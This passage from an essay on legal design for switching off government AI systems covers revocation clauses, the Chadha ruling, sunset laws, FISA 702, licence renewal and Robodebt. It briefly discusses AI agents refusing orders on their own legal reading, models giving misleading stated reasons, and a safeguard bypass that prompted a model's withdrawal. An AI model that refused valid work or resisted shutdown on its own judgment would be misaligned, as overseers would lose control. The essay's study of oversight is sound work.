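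Critics could fairly object that an endless suspension amounts to a repeal without public comment. After a set period, such as a year, the director should therefore have to either propose a repeal or publish reasons for continuing the suspension. The system should stay off in the meantime. If the suspension expired automatically, a faulty system could restart because somebody missed a deadline.

### Money and past decisions

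> On suspension or revocation, the Office pays only for work it has accepted. The Office does not promise any minimum use. The Provider's authority is not property and secures no debt.

This prevents a bill like the $7 million that the office would owe for a system it no longer used. It is stricter than the standard US federal clause, which also covers reasonable costs of winding down. A firm that spends $1 million on set-up and could lose the work in the second month will therefore raise its price or not bid. To avoid this, the office can pay for set-up as a separate item on delivery. That may cost just as much, but the money is spent before anyone has to decide whether to stop. The last sentence makes it harder for the provider to claim a property right that outlasts its authority, or a power that the office could not revoke because it was given as security.

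Decisions that the system has already made need a rule as well:

> Revocation does not cancel a decision that the Office has sent to a claimant. The Director may reopen such decisions, individually or by class, but may not recover money that a claimant received in good faith. An output that the Office has not sent has no effect until a caseworker adopts it.

Without the first sentence, somebody could argue that every award became invalid when the system's authority was revoked. Because decisions can be reopened by class, claimants don't have to challenge them one by one, as visa applicants must under Australia's Migration Act. The last sentence applies to letters still waiting to be printed. The office bears the loss from overpayments, which seems right because it chose the system.

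### Who should hold the power

Giving one official the power to revoke the delegation makes it clear who is responsible. But that official may be on leave, or may have championed the system and be slow to admit it has failed.

Letting each of several officials suspend the system alone makes a missed shutdown less likely. Suppose the system develops a serious fault, and each of three officials has a 60 per cent chance of acting on it. If any of them may suspend the system alone, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent. If all three must agree, the chance of a suspension drops to 0.6³, or about 22 per cent. Separate powers also make needless shutdowns more likely. If each official has a 2 per cent chance of needlessly stopping a sound system in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is nearly 6 per cent.

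These figures assume that the officials judge independently. In practice, people who read the same reports and fear the same minister will tend to miss the same fault, so the office should choose people who see different evidence, such as the head of appeals and a senior caseworker. A needless suspension costs a benefits office some delay, which is a reasonable price for catching more real faults. For a power grid it might not be. Restarting the system should take two signatures, and permanent revocation can stay with the director, because it is seldom urgent once the system is off. (Whether any of these officials should have a duty to act is a separate question.)

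An outside regulator or auditor has no reputation at stake in the system, but knows less about it and will usually act more slowly. For US federal agencies, an independent commission could hold the stop power, but its members might lose their jobs for using it against the president's wishes. On the Congressional Research Service's reading of *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can now probably dismiss the members of most such commissions at will. States and other countries may be freer to protect an outside body's members from dismissal.

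### Why Congress cannot keep a veto for one house

A legislature that authorises an AI system may want a way to revoke that authority quickly, such as a clause that lets either house end it by resolution. In Britain, either house can annul many kinds of regulation this way. The Supreme Court ruled this out for the US Congress in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed a student visa. An immigration judge suspended his deportation because it would cause extreme hardship, using a power that Congress had delegated to the Attorney General. The statute let either house overturn a suspension, and the House of Representatives did so for Chadha and five others, without a debate or a recorded vote. The Supreme Court held that the House had in effect legislated, because its resolution changed the legal rights of people outside Congress. Legislation must pass both houses and go to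 the president, who may veto it. A repeal must go through the same steps, so Congress is bound by a delegation until new legislation changes or ends it.

A one-house veto over an AI system could leave Congress worse off than having no veto. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026), courts have generally struck down such vetoes and left the rest of the statute standing. The agency would then keep the delegated power without the check Congress relied on when granting it. A drafter who still wants the veto should provide that the delegation ends if a court strikes it down. Congress still enacts veto clauses, nearly 1,000 of them between *Chadha* and the end of 2013 by one survey's count. Agencies sometimes obey them because they depend on Congress for money.

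Legal Planet's *Bring Back the Legislative Veto!!* (2026) calls for restoring the legislative veto. The case for doing so rests on the veto problem that Justice Gorsuch raised in *Slaughter* and that *Delegation Running Ratchet* also describes: power is easier to delegate than to retrieve. Gorsuch had already written in a February 2026 tariff case that a power the Court reads into a doubtful statute "may prove almost impossible for Congress to retrieve" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

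In *Congress Has More Power Than It Thinks*, Dreeben, Sanchez and O'Brien-Powers (2026) argue that this view is too gloomy. They point out that President Obama objected to limits on moving Guantanamo detainees in 2011 but signed them because they were attached to a spending bill he needed. They also cite laws that took powers back and passed with large majorities, including the recent repeal of the 1991 and 2002 authorisations for war in Iraq.

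Their examples show that Congress can take power back, but give little evidence that it can do so quickly. The older Iraq authorisation had lasted more than 30 years. In 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency that President Trump was using to fund a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution. In 2023 President Biden signed a similar resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency, which he had already planned to end a month later. For an AI system, the most practical of these tools is probably a spending bill that forbids the agency to pay for running it, but both houses would have to agree on it and might have to wait for the next budget.

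### What Congress can do instead

The Court in *Chadha* approved reporting requirements and time limits on delegated power. Congress can, for example, make an agency report a planned action and wait 45 days, which gives both houses time to legislate against it. An agency should have to wait before deploying, expanding or restarting an AI system, but not before stopping one.

Congress also has to choose what happens if it does nothing. Under a disapproval procedure, the agency may go ahead unless both houses pass a resolution against it, and the president can veto that resolution. Under an approval procedure, the agency may not go ahead until both houses pass a resolution in favour, so inaction keeps the system off. Approval is a much safer default for shutdown, but it raises a constitutional doubt if the agency already has the authority to act, because one house can then block it by refusing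 to vote. Critics of a bill that would require approval for major regulations call this effectively a one-house veto. The doubt is smaller if the statute withholds the authority and the agency only proposes that Congress grant it.

Congress cannot avoid *Chadha* by giving a veto to a body it controls. When it transferred two Washington airports to a new authority, it set up a review board of nine members of Congress with power to block the authority's decisions. The Supreme Court struck this down. Congress then replaced the veto with a power to recommend changes and delay decisions. The federal appeals court in Washington struck that down too, mainly because the board could choose when to impose a delay and the authority could not override it.

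Courts have been more receptive to a pause triggered by an outsider. When a losing bidder for a federal contract complains to the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, the agency must generally put the contract on hold. Two federal appeals courts upheld this rule, noting that the hold is limited in time, that the agency can override it for compelling reasons, and that the Comptroller General's recommendation does not bind the agency. A similar clause for AI might suspend a system for 60 days when someone it has harmed complains to the auditor, unless the agency head overrides the suspension in writing. The clause would carry some legal risk because the Supreme Court has never ruled on this sort of hold, and halting a running public service is more intrusive than delaying a contract.

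### Requiring approval for each deployment

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026), from the research organisation Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), proposes that Congress ban AI from "Protected Use Cases" unless a statute approves the particular deployment. Possible protected uses include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments.

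The president would send Congress a description of the system, its test results and safeguards, who may use it and for what, and which changes the agency may make without asking again. After negotiation, Congress would pass an ordinary act approving that deployment. Officials who wilfully broke the ban, and vendors who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. Congress would approve testing in advance, and probably narrow AI systems too. Many agencies, quite possibly including those that pay benefits, would be exempt.

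This design helps with shutdown because the ban stays in force while the approval is in effect. If the approval ends for any reason, using the system becomes unlawful without anybody having to order a stop. O'Keefe suggests that in risky cases a breach of any required safeguard could void the approval. But somebody would still have to establish the breach, and filing a report late could make a sound system illegal immediately. It would be better to reserve automatic voiding for serious breaches, such as use for a purpose Congress had not approved. If Congress changed its mind, it would have to pass another act, which the president could again veto. That is a reason to give every approval an expiry date.

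O'Keefe concedes that Congress is gridlocked and polarised, and that requiring its approval could cripple the government's ability to act, but argues that automating the executive without closer oversight would be worse, and that early Congresses controlled military spending down to soldiers' daily rations. O'Keefe also proposes a congressional AI office with expert staff for each party, which would help with Congress's lack of expertise but not much with gridlock. Gridlock keeps unapproved systems out of use, but it also blocks safer successors, so an agency might keep using an approved model with known weaknesses. Congress should therefore allow safety fixes in advance, along with maintenance and cybersecurity changes.

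### Lessons from nondelegation and hard-look review

Legislatures and courts have long had to control agencies that know more than they do. In a 2025 paper on delegating AI governance, Caputo asks which of their methods would work for AI.

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit about major questions. Caputo suggests that a delegation to AI should likewise come with clear guidance, and that some matters, such as critical risk thresholds or the military use of autonomous AI, might stay out of bounds unless people closely direct the work. This supports a closed list, but the doctrine is a weak model for a drafter because the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking such a principle only in 1935. The Court has also accepted standards as loose as "the public interest", which is much less strict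 than a list of two named decisions.

Courts applied hard-look review to the seat-belt rule in *State Farm*. Under this method, judges who cannot assess an agency's science can still check whether it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons. Caputo would ask AI systems for reasons too. The paper adds that monitoring a model's written reasoning and interpretability research (the study of how models work internally) might eventually give more assurance than courts get from human agencies.

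A model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with what produced its answer. Officials do this too, but a court can question them under oath. The instrument should therefore require the office to keep the inputs, the output and the exact version of the system for every decision, so that a reviewer can run the case again with one fact changed. For example, if the system attributes a refusal to the applicant's income, but changing only the postcode produces an award, the stated reason was incomplete.

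Hard-look review can also obstruct a shutdown, since the Court set aside a repeal in *State Farm*. A drafter should require a full record and public consultation when an agency grants or extends a system's authority, but only a short written explanation when it suspends the system.

### When the system restrains the officials who can switch it off

Making a system easier to switch off gives its supervisors more power over it, which is a serious objection if the system is also supposed to keep those supervisors within the law.

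O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI*, argue that AI agents in government should refuse illegal orders. A human official may refuse out of conscience or for fear of being prosecuted or sued, but an AI agent built only to obey has neither reason. In their example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue a human warden, but might have no remedy if an AI agent did the same, because the agent is not a "person" under the civil rights statute, the staff it deceived did nothing knowingly wrong, and the state may be immune. They would therefore test whether agents obey the law before giving them sensitive government roles, and let courts set aside directives issued by lawless agents.

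Suppose a president wants political opponents audited, and the system that selects tax audits refuses to select them. Under the revocation clause, an official could shut the system off without cause and replace it with an obedient one the same day. A president can dismiss human officials too, but replacing thousands of them takes time, and some of the replacements may also refuse.

Making the law-following system hard to switch off would be a mistake. *Law-Following AI* warns that an agent's own reading of the law might lead it to "radically unorthodox legal conclusions". People would need to be able to stop an agent that wrongly refused every valid warrant, however sure it was of its reasoning. Refusing to act is also different from refusing to stop, so a well-designed agent could decline an unlawful audit and still accept an order to shut down, even one it judged unlawful.

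A better answer is to separate the power to suspend a system from the power to replace it:

> Any officer named in Schedule 2 may suspend the System. During a suspension, only human officials may decide the matters in Schedule 1. Nobody may use another AI system, or a changed version of the System, for those matters until the approving body has approved it by name.

The president in the example could still have the audit system switched off within minutes, but human auditors would then take over the work. They can refuse an unlawful order and may be liable if they carry it out. Unless the system was faulty, the president would have much less reason to suspend it, because doing so would not provide an obedient substitute.

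The ban on changed versions has to cover instructions and thresholds as well as the model, since an official could otherwise change the system's behavior by rewriting the prompt. It can make exceptions for security repairs and for restoring an approved version. The approving body should be independent of the official whom the system restrains. That is difficult in the US executive branch after *Slaughter*, so for the most dangerous uses the approval would have to come from Congress, as O'Keefe proposes. In a company, any duty manager might be allowed to suspend a system, while only the board could approve its replacement.

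Splitting the powers works less well when no human auditors remain, because suspending the system then ends all audits, which may be exactly what a corrupt official wants. It also works less well when the system reports abuses, because an official with something to hide would be glad to suspend it. O'Keefe and colleagues, in their research agenda on AI in the executive branch, ask whether AI systems there could make such reports to Congress automatically. The instrument can require staff to continue the work by hand, notify the legislature of every suspension the same day, and keep the system's logs where the official cannot delete them. These measures make an abusive suspension visible but don't prevent it.

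In the United States, the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. *Law-Following AI* leaves open whether the Constitution allows Congress to require AI agents that would sometimes refuse to follow those interpretations. If a court held that it does not, Congress could not make such refusals a condition of approval. Congress could probably still require human officials to take over during a suspension, because that rule doesn't depend on how the AI system interprets the law.

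## Making the authority expire unless it is renewed

Even a well-drafted revocation clause has no effect until somebody uses it. A sunset provision ends a power or programme on a set date unless somebody renews it. If the housing-benefit regulation authorises the system for two years without renewal, the system then loses its authority to decide claims even if nobody acts to stop it.

Gersen (2007) observes in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ only in whether they lapse or continue by default, but that this difference is large because passing any law takes so much effort. When the first US Congress debated import duties, Elbridge Gerry argued that if the law had no end date, the president or a single house could block its repeal. With an end date, either house can end the power by refusing to renew it. This resembles the one-house veto that the Supreme Court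 struck down in *Chadha*, but it is lawful because Congress renews the power by ordinary legislation. An end date also addresses much of Justice Gorsuch's worry about retrieving power, since a president cannot veto a failure to renew.

The US Constitution has a rule of this kind, which limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton argued that it would make Congress regularly reconsider the army and vote in public, and give the opposition a chance to raise the alarm each time. Gersen finds this plausible but far from certain. Legislators may pass a temporary law more readily than a permanent one, and may look at it less closely when it comes up for renewal.

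An AI statute should also set an expiry date only for the system's authority. The power to suspend the system, the duty to keep records and the caseworkers' own power to decide should all be permanent, because a protection with an expiry date can lapse. In 1994 Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years, and when it let the ban lapse, selling them became legal again.

### Dates, events and new versions

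A fixed expiry date suits most delegations because everyone knows it in advance and nobody has to prove anything for the authority to end. But the date has no connection to how the system performs. Under a two-year term, a system that goes wrong in its first month keeps its authority for another 23 months unless somebody revokes it, so the delegation still needs a revocation clause.

The authority can also end when a specified event occurs, such as the departure of the last trained caseworkers. This suits an approval that depended on a condition that might change. But someone has to establish that the event has happened, and the people best placed to do so may not want to. The drafter should choose events that an outsider can check, and provide that the authority also ends if the office fails to publish on time the figure that shows whether the event has happened.

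Approval can also expire whenever the system changes to a new version. The office based its approval on tests of one version, and a new one might make different mistakes, perhaps about different people, even if it is more accurate overall. This kind of expiry suits systems that a provider can change remotely, especially if errors could do serious harm or are hard to reverse.

Like the ban on changed versions during a suspension, this trigger should cover changes to the instructions and thresholds as well as to the model. But if security repairs also end the approval, the office has a reason to delay them. The provider may also retire the approved version before the new one is approved, leaving the office without a version it can lawfully use. The contract should require the provider to keep the old version available for, say, six months after announcing its replacement.

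One clause can combine all three:

> The System's authority ends on the earliest of: (a) 30 June 2029; (b) the last day of any quarter for which the Office has not published figures showing at least 20 trained caseworkers in post; and (c) the day anyone changes the System's model, instructions or decision thresholds, except to make a security repair listed in Schedule 3.

If nobody yet knows whether the system works, the office can run an experiment. The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás distinguishes ordinary sunsets from experimental legislation, in which the legislature tries a rule on a limited group for a limited time, evaluates it, and then decides whether to extend it to everyone. The housing-benefit office could use its system in half its districts, chosen at random, and leave the other half to caseworkers. After two years it would have a fair comparison and plenty of staff who still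 knew how to assess claims. The drawback is that similar claimants would be treated differently for two years, which the regulation would have to authorise expressly.

### What the state sunset laws achieved

In 1976, Colorado became the first American state to pass a general sunset law. Woodard and Howe (1989), in *Legislative Oversight of Regulatory Agencies*, describe its aim as ending regulation that the public did not need for its protection. By 1982, 35 states had passed such laws, according to *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982), published by Common Cause, a citizens' group that had promoted the idea.

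The Colorado statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 24-34-104*, gives a new regulatory agency or function at most 10 years and allows renewals of up to 15 years. Before each expiry date, a state department evaluates the agency's performance and a legislative committee holds a public hearing. The agency must show that the public needs it and that its regulation is the least restrictive that serves the public interest. If the legislature does nothing, the agency has one year to wind up its affairs and must then stop operating. The process generally excludes the main state departments and basic functions such as tax collection, according to the Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services' *The Sunset Process*, so Colorado mostly applies automatic expiry to bodies it could manage without.

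The best-known record of expiring authority comes from Texas, where the law abolishes an agency on a set date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, typically for another 12 years (Sunset Advisory Commission, *Report to the 89th Legislature*, 2025). The commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* lists 603 reviews since 1977. Texas abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, about 7 per cent of the number of reviews. It abolished another 54 but transferred their work or merged them with other bodies.

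Some reviews could never have ended in abolition. The Sunset Advisory Commission reports that this was true of nine of the 12 bodies under review in the 2024–25 cycle. Among agencies that could have been abolished, the share that were is therefore higher than 7 per cent. But abolishing an agency often leaves its work in place. In 2025 the legislature ended the Texas Lottery Commission by declining to pass its sunset bill, and a separate bill moved the lottery to the state's licensing department. An AI system could survive in the same way, under a new name in another office, unless the instrument ends the function as well as the body that runs it.

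The threat of abolition seems to change agencies more often than it ends them. Since 2001 about 80 per cent of the Texas commission's recommendations to the legislature have become law. A study from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, concludes that sunset review is best understood as a bargaining method that gives part-time legislatures more influence over agencies. Whoever renews an AI system's authority could likewise demand better records or a narrower list of decisions the system may make.

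Assessments of sunset laws vary. March (1982), in *Colorado's Sunset Review 1976‐1981*, describes five years of trial and error in which the review process eventually became cost-effective. Kysar (2011) argues that sunsets tend not to give lawmakers the better information or flexibility that supporters promise. According to Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, research findings are mixed and enthusiasm had faded by the 1990s, by which time several states had repealed or replaced their laws. An expiry date creates an occasion to review the AI system but doesn't produce the evidence for that review, so the instrument has to require the evidence separately.

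### How long a renewable delegation lasts

A short term can still produce a long life. Let T be the length of each term and r the chance of renewal at the end of it, and assume that each renewal is independent of the others. The system certainly serves its first term. It serves a second with probability r, a third with probability r², and so on. Its expected life is therefore:

T + rT + r²T + … = T/(1 − r)

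| Length of term | 50% chance of renewal | 75% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 2 years | 4 years | 8 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years |

Authority granted for two years at a time, with a 90 per cent chance of renewal at each review, lasts 20 years on average, although slightly more than half of such grants would end within 14. If the chance of renewal is 50 per cent, the average is only four years. Halving the term helps less if it makes reviews more routine, because authority granted for one year at a time with a 95 per cent chance of renewal also lasts 20 years on average.

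Sunset clauses most often fail because renewal becomes routine. If the Texas record meant a 7 per cent chance of abolition at each review, a body with a 12-year term could expect to last about 170 years. The true expected lifespan must be shorter, since many of the reviews could not lead to abolition, but it would still be long for a body that supposedly expires every 12 years.

The formula leaves out dependence, which tends to grow. At the first renewal the office may still have caseworkers who remember how to assess claims. By the third they may have left. Suppose the chance of refusal is 50 per cent at the first renewal and halves at each one after that. The system then has a 29 per cent chance of being renewed every time. This is a reason to make the first review the most demanding.

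The formula also treats sound and faulty systems alike, although reviews are meant to tell them apart. If reviewers renew sound systems 95 per cent of the time and faulty ones 30 per cent of the time, then with two-year terms the sound systems last an average of 40 years and the faulty ones just under three. If reviewers can't tell the difference, a low renewal rate merely ends sound systems sooner.

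### The surveillance power that outlived its expiry date

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let US intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American phone and internet companies without a court order for each target. The government depends heavily on this power. Congress created it in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In 2024 the Senate narrowly missed the midnight deadline before voting to renew it, according to Newsday.

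The next deadline, in April 2026, led to two short extensions. President Trump signed the first on 18 April, as Kim (2026) reported in *Trump Signs FISA Extension Bill Into Law, White House Says*, and the second on 30 April, as the White House announced in *Congressional Bill S. 4465 Signed into Law* (2026). On 11 June the House refused to extend the power again. EPIC, a privacy group, blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). Another cause had little to do with the power's merits. According to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, Democratic support collapsed after Trump chose a loyalist mortgage official as temporary head of the intelligence agencies.

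Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition clause keeps every existing order and directive in force until its own expiry date. The surveillance court read a similar clause the same way in 2008, after an earlier surveillance law expired. The court reportedly approved another year of collection in March 2026, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. A company that refuses to cooperate can still face a court order and then contempt proceedings.

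A transition clause usefully prevents a sudden stop, but it also lets an agency extend a power that is about to lapse by obtaining a long approval just beforehand. A reviewer should therefore check when the activity must end, which may be much later than when the statute expires. A drafter can limit this delay by providing that no approval outlasts the power behind it by more than, say, 60 days.

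After March 2027 the government would generally need an individual court order, based on probable cause, for each target. It had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), and it says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026). The slower court process probably could not cover nearly as many targets, so much of this collection would probably stop suddenly. When a power's expiry would cause such a sudden loss, legislators come under pressure to renew it unchanged, and officials look for ways around the expiry. In June two Republican committee chairs urged the administration to find other ways of collecting the intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap.

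Supporters of section 702 also want to avoid a separate vote on it. Senator Mike Rounds described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Representative Jim Himes, a Democratic supporter, wanted to finish before the new Congress met because he expected it to pass "a very different 702". More than 25 civil society groups objected to adding the renewal at that stage, and as of 18 November the negotiators had not decided whether to include it. Congress did the same in December 2023, when it put a four-month extension into that year's defence bill. When a renewal is part of a larger bill, legislators can't vote against it without voting against the whole bill, so the sunset no longer forces a decision on the power alone.

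Still, the expiry dates gave Congress some leverage. When it renewed section 702 in 2024, it wrote into law the FBI's internal approval rules for searching Americans' data. By the FBI's count, these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The bureau already had the rules before the renewal, so the statute doesn't explain the whole decline.

### Licences that stay in force while a renewal is pending

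Some approvals stay in force past their expiry date without anyone voting to renew them. In US federal law, this happens under section 558(c) of title 5, reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*. The section applies to licences, which the Act defines broadly enough to include most kinds of official permission. It would therefore cover a federal regulator's approval of a private company's AI system, but not an agency's own decision to use one.

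Section 558(c) requires the agency to decide licence applications within a reasonable time. Before the agency starts proceedings to withdraw, suspend, revoke or annul a licence, it must give the licensee written notice of the facts or conduct that may justify the action, and a chance to show that it complies with the law or to start complying. The agency can skip both steps if the licensee acted wilfully, or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise".

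Under the final sentence, a licence for a continuing activity does not expire until the agency finally decides the renewal application, provided the licensee has made a "timely and sufficient application" under the agency's rules. Suppose a regulator licenses a pipeline company's AI control system until 31 December. The company applies to renew in October, and the regulator, which is short of staff, does not refuse the application until the following October. The system has then run lawfully for nine extra months, although the regulator eventually decided it should not be running.

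The rule is fair to an ordinary business, which shouldn't have to close because an official is slow. It suits AI systems less well because their behaviour or their surroundings may have changed since the last tests. The notice rule also suits them poorly, because a company may have broken no rule when its system becomes dangerous and so may have nothing to correct. The agency would then have to rely on the safety exception and explain why it applied.

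Congress can expressly displace these rules for a particular licence:

> Section 558(c) of title 5, United States Code, does not apply to the suspension or expiry of an approval under this Act. An approval ends on its expiry date even if an application to renew it is pending.

To protect companies from slow officials, the statute could require the agency to decide within 90 days and let the agency's head grant one short extension in writing. Without such a statute, an agency can still use its own rules on what makes an application timely and sufficient. It might require an application six months before the expiry date, with test results for the current version, so that an incomplete form sent in the last week does not keep the licence in force. Colorado deals with a related problem by ending licences when the issuing agency's wind-up period ends, whatever their expiry date, and refunding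 part of the fee.

### Drafting the renewal

The strongest protection against routine renewal is to make the party that wants the system produce new evidence. The housing-benefit regulation might provide:

> The Board may renew the System's authority for up to two years. The Office must first publish (a) tests of the current version on a random sample of claims from the past six months, compared with caseworkers' decisions on the same claims; (b) the results of all appeals since the last renewal; and (c) the cost and time needed to do the work without the System. If the evidence leaves doubt about whether the System should continue, the Board must refuse to renew.

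The last sentence follows Colorado in putting the burden on whoever seeks renewal. This burden matters most when the evidence is thin, which is common because the office may have stopped collecting the data that would expose a fault. The board decides rather than the director, because the director may have championed the system. The cost estimate in (c) lets the board see whether the office is becoming more dependent on the system with each term. The estimate should not itself be a ground for renewal, because the office could then make renewal more likely by neglecting its caseworkers.

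The evidence should also address any known fault. In June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and the company withdrew both from everyone because it could not sort users by nationality. According to Perez, a method of bypassing Anthropic's safeguards had prompted the order, and access returned in stages over the next three weeks, after the company had trained a filter to block that method. A board can similarly renew a system's authority for one kind of decision and wait for better evidence on the others.

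Repeated extensions need a limit:

> The Board may extend a term once, by up to 60 days, to complete its review. No renewal or extension may continue the System's authority beyond 30 June 2035. A renewal must not deal with any other matter.

Without the first sentence, a board that is never ready can keep a system running on stopgaps. The 2035 limit means the office must eventually make a new regulation, with public consultation, for what will almost certainly be a very different system. The rule against combining renewals comes from Colorado, where a sunset bill may continue only one agency, but in the Texas Legislature a single bill moved the dates for several bodies from 2025 to 2029. A separate bill guarantees a separate vote but not careful scrutiny, and a legislature can always override the rule in a later statute.

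An organisation with many systems should also stagger the dates on which their authority expires. If 24 systems have two-year terms that all end in the same week, the board will probably renew them as a batch. If the dates are spread evenly, one system comes up for renewal each month. Each system's contract should end on the same day as its authority, so that the organisation isn't left paying for a system it is no longer allowed to use.

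If the board refuses renewal, the work should return to people in steps:

> When the System's authority expires, caseworkers decide all new claims. For 60 days the System may continue to calculate the weekly amount of existing awards. This period does not apply if anyone has suspended the System because of a fault.

This gives the office time to move its existing cases but stops the system from refusing anyone new. Colorado's one-year wind-up, during which an agency keeps its full powers, would be too long for software that repeats its errors in every similar case. It also creates a second deadline, since the legislature can revive the agency at any time during the year. None of this works if the office has no staff to take over, so it needs a fallback well before the expiry date. Emergency orders need separate time limits, for different reasons.

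Sunset clauses have drawbacks that the drafter should acknowledge. A provider that may lose its authority after two years will charge more or invest less. Each renewal also invites lobbying, and the provider's representatives are likely to be better paid than the claimants'. For a minor system, such as one that only sorts the post, a five-year term and a short review would be enough.

### Chips that stop unless someone reauthorises them

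Researchers have proposed a hardware version of the same default, often called offline licensing. A regulator or manufacturer would issue each AI chip a digitally signed licence for a set amount of computing. The chip would check the signature, count the work it did and shut down or slow down when the allowance ran out. Its owner would need a new licence to keep it running. Nobody would need to find the chip or send it a command, so the method could work even if the owner refused to cooperate.

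The design depends on chips that resist tampering and on the secrecy of the key that signs the licences. An attacker who stole the key could authorise any chip indefinitely. One who blocked new licences could shut down a hospital's systems along with a dangerous model, because the chips stop without a licence regardless of what they are used for. An issued licence keeps working until it runs out, so this method is slow in an emergency unless the allowances are small. Small allowances require frequent renewals, and a regulator that handles thousands a day will probably automate its approvals.

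The expiry of a chip's licence also does not change the law, so a clause that reserves decisions to the system would still bind the office after the chips stopped. The legal authority should therefore expire no later than the licence, and caseworkers should already have the power to take over.

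## Deciding who must stop the system and on what evidence

An expiry date limits how long a faulty system can run, but the system will only stop sooner if someone decides to stop it. People with the power to stop a system often don't use it. This was the case in 340 of the 972 incidents in Perez's study that nothing stopped.

The riders at a station near Boston all had such a power on 27 February 2026, when Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. As Perez recounts, people passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and McCluskey died ten days later. Anyone could have pressed the button, but none of the riders had a duty to. (Bystanders are not always so passive. In a study of public conflicts that Perez cites, at least one person intervened in nine cases out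 of ten.)

An official in charge of an AI system has further reasons not to suspend it. If a benefits manager suspends the system, a backlog builds up within days and everyone knows who caused it. If the manager leaves it running, the people it wrongly refuses are scattered, many never appeal, and the blame is shared with the provider, the lawyers and the minister. A clause that only permits the manager to suspend the system does not change these incentives.

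### How Robodebt kept running

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long officials can leave a stop power unused. The benefits agency, Centrelink, based each fortnight's payment on what a person earned in that fortnight, while the tax office held only annual totals. The scheme compared Centrelink's earnings records with those totals. If they didn't match and the person did not supply payslips, the software divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as their earnings for each fortnight.

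Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income during that time. Averaging the $26,000 over the whole year gave $1,000 a fortnight, so the software counted $13,000 as undeclared income and calculated that the person owed money back. In a post on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy, a researcher who wrote about the method in 2017 recalls thinking that Centrelink "couldn't possibly have done that".

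The method was also unlawful, because an annual average does not prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Government lawyers had warned of this in late 2014, before the scheme began. The report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme traces how officials set the legal concerns aside while seeking Cabinet approval, and follows the scheme from a pilot in April 2015 to November 2019. By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking regulator.

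In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging could not establish a debt. Other members reached similar decisions. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, neither appealed nor changed its method. The commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, where the rulings would have become public. By not appealing, the government kept each loss out of public view and continued collecting from everyone else.

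Several things made it easy to continue the scheme. The government had already counted the expected savings in its budget. Each tribunal ruling settled only one person's debt, and no official was responsible for reviewing the rulings together. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was unlawful, but the department that had asked for it never obtained a final version. The commission found that the minister responsible in early 2017 had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Outside scrutiny did little to stop the scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that it survived several inquiries by oversight bodies, and the commission criticised the Ombudsman's office as well as the departments.

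A lawsuit that the government could not avoid ended the scheme. In an earlier test case, Centrelink had recalculated the claimant's debt as zero, which left the court with nothing to decide. Deanna Amato then challenged a debt of $2,754, for which Centrelink had taken her tax refund. On 27 November 2019 the Federal Court set the debt aside with the government's consent, after the government accepted that averaged income alone could not establish it. As BTW Media points out, the court therefore did not rule on the whole scheme after a contested trial. But in the same month the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income.

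By then the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. In 2020 it settled a class action by refunding the money, cancelling the remaining debts and paying A$112 million, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. The commission calculated that the scheme had cost about A$565 million more than it saved. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

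Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than AI, but a more sophisticated system could have kept running in the same way. The departments had the technical means and legal authority to stop averaging at any time in those four and a half years, but no rule required a department that lost on a point of law to either appeal or stop. In its response to the commission, the Australian Government accepted that institutional checks should have stopped the scheme long before the case reached the Federal Court. Perez's database records Robodebt as a system that a court stopped, so it isn't among the 340 incidents with an unused stop.

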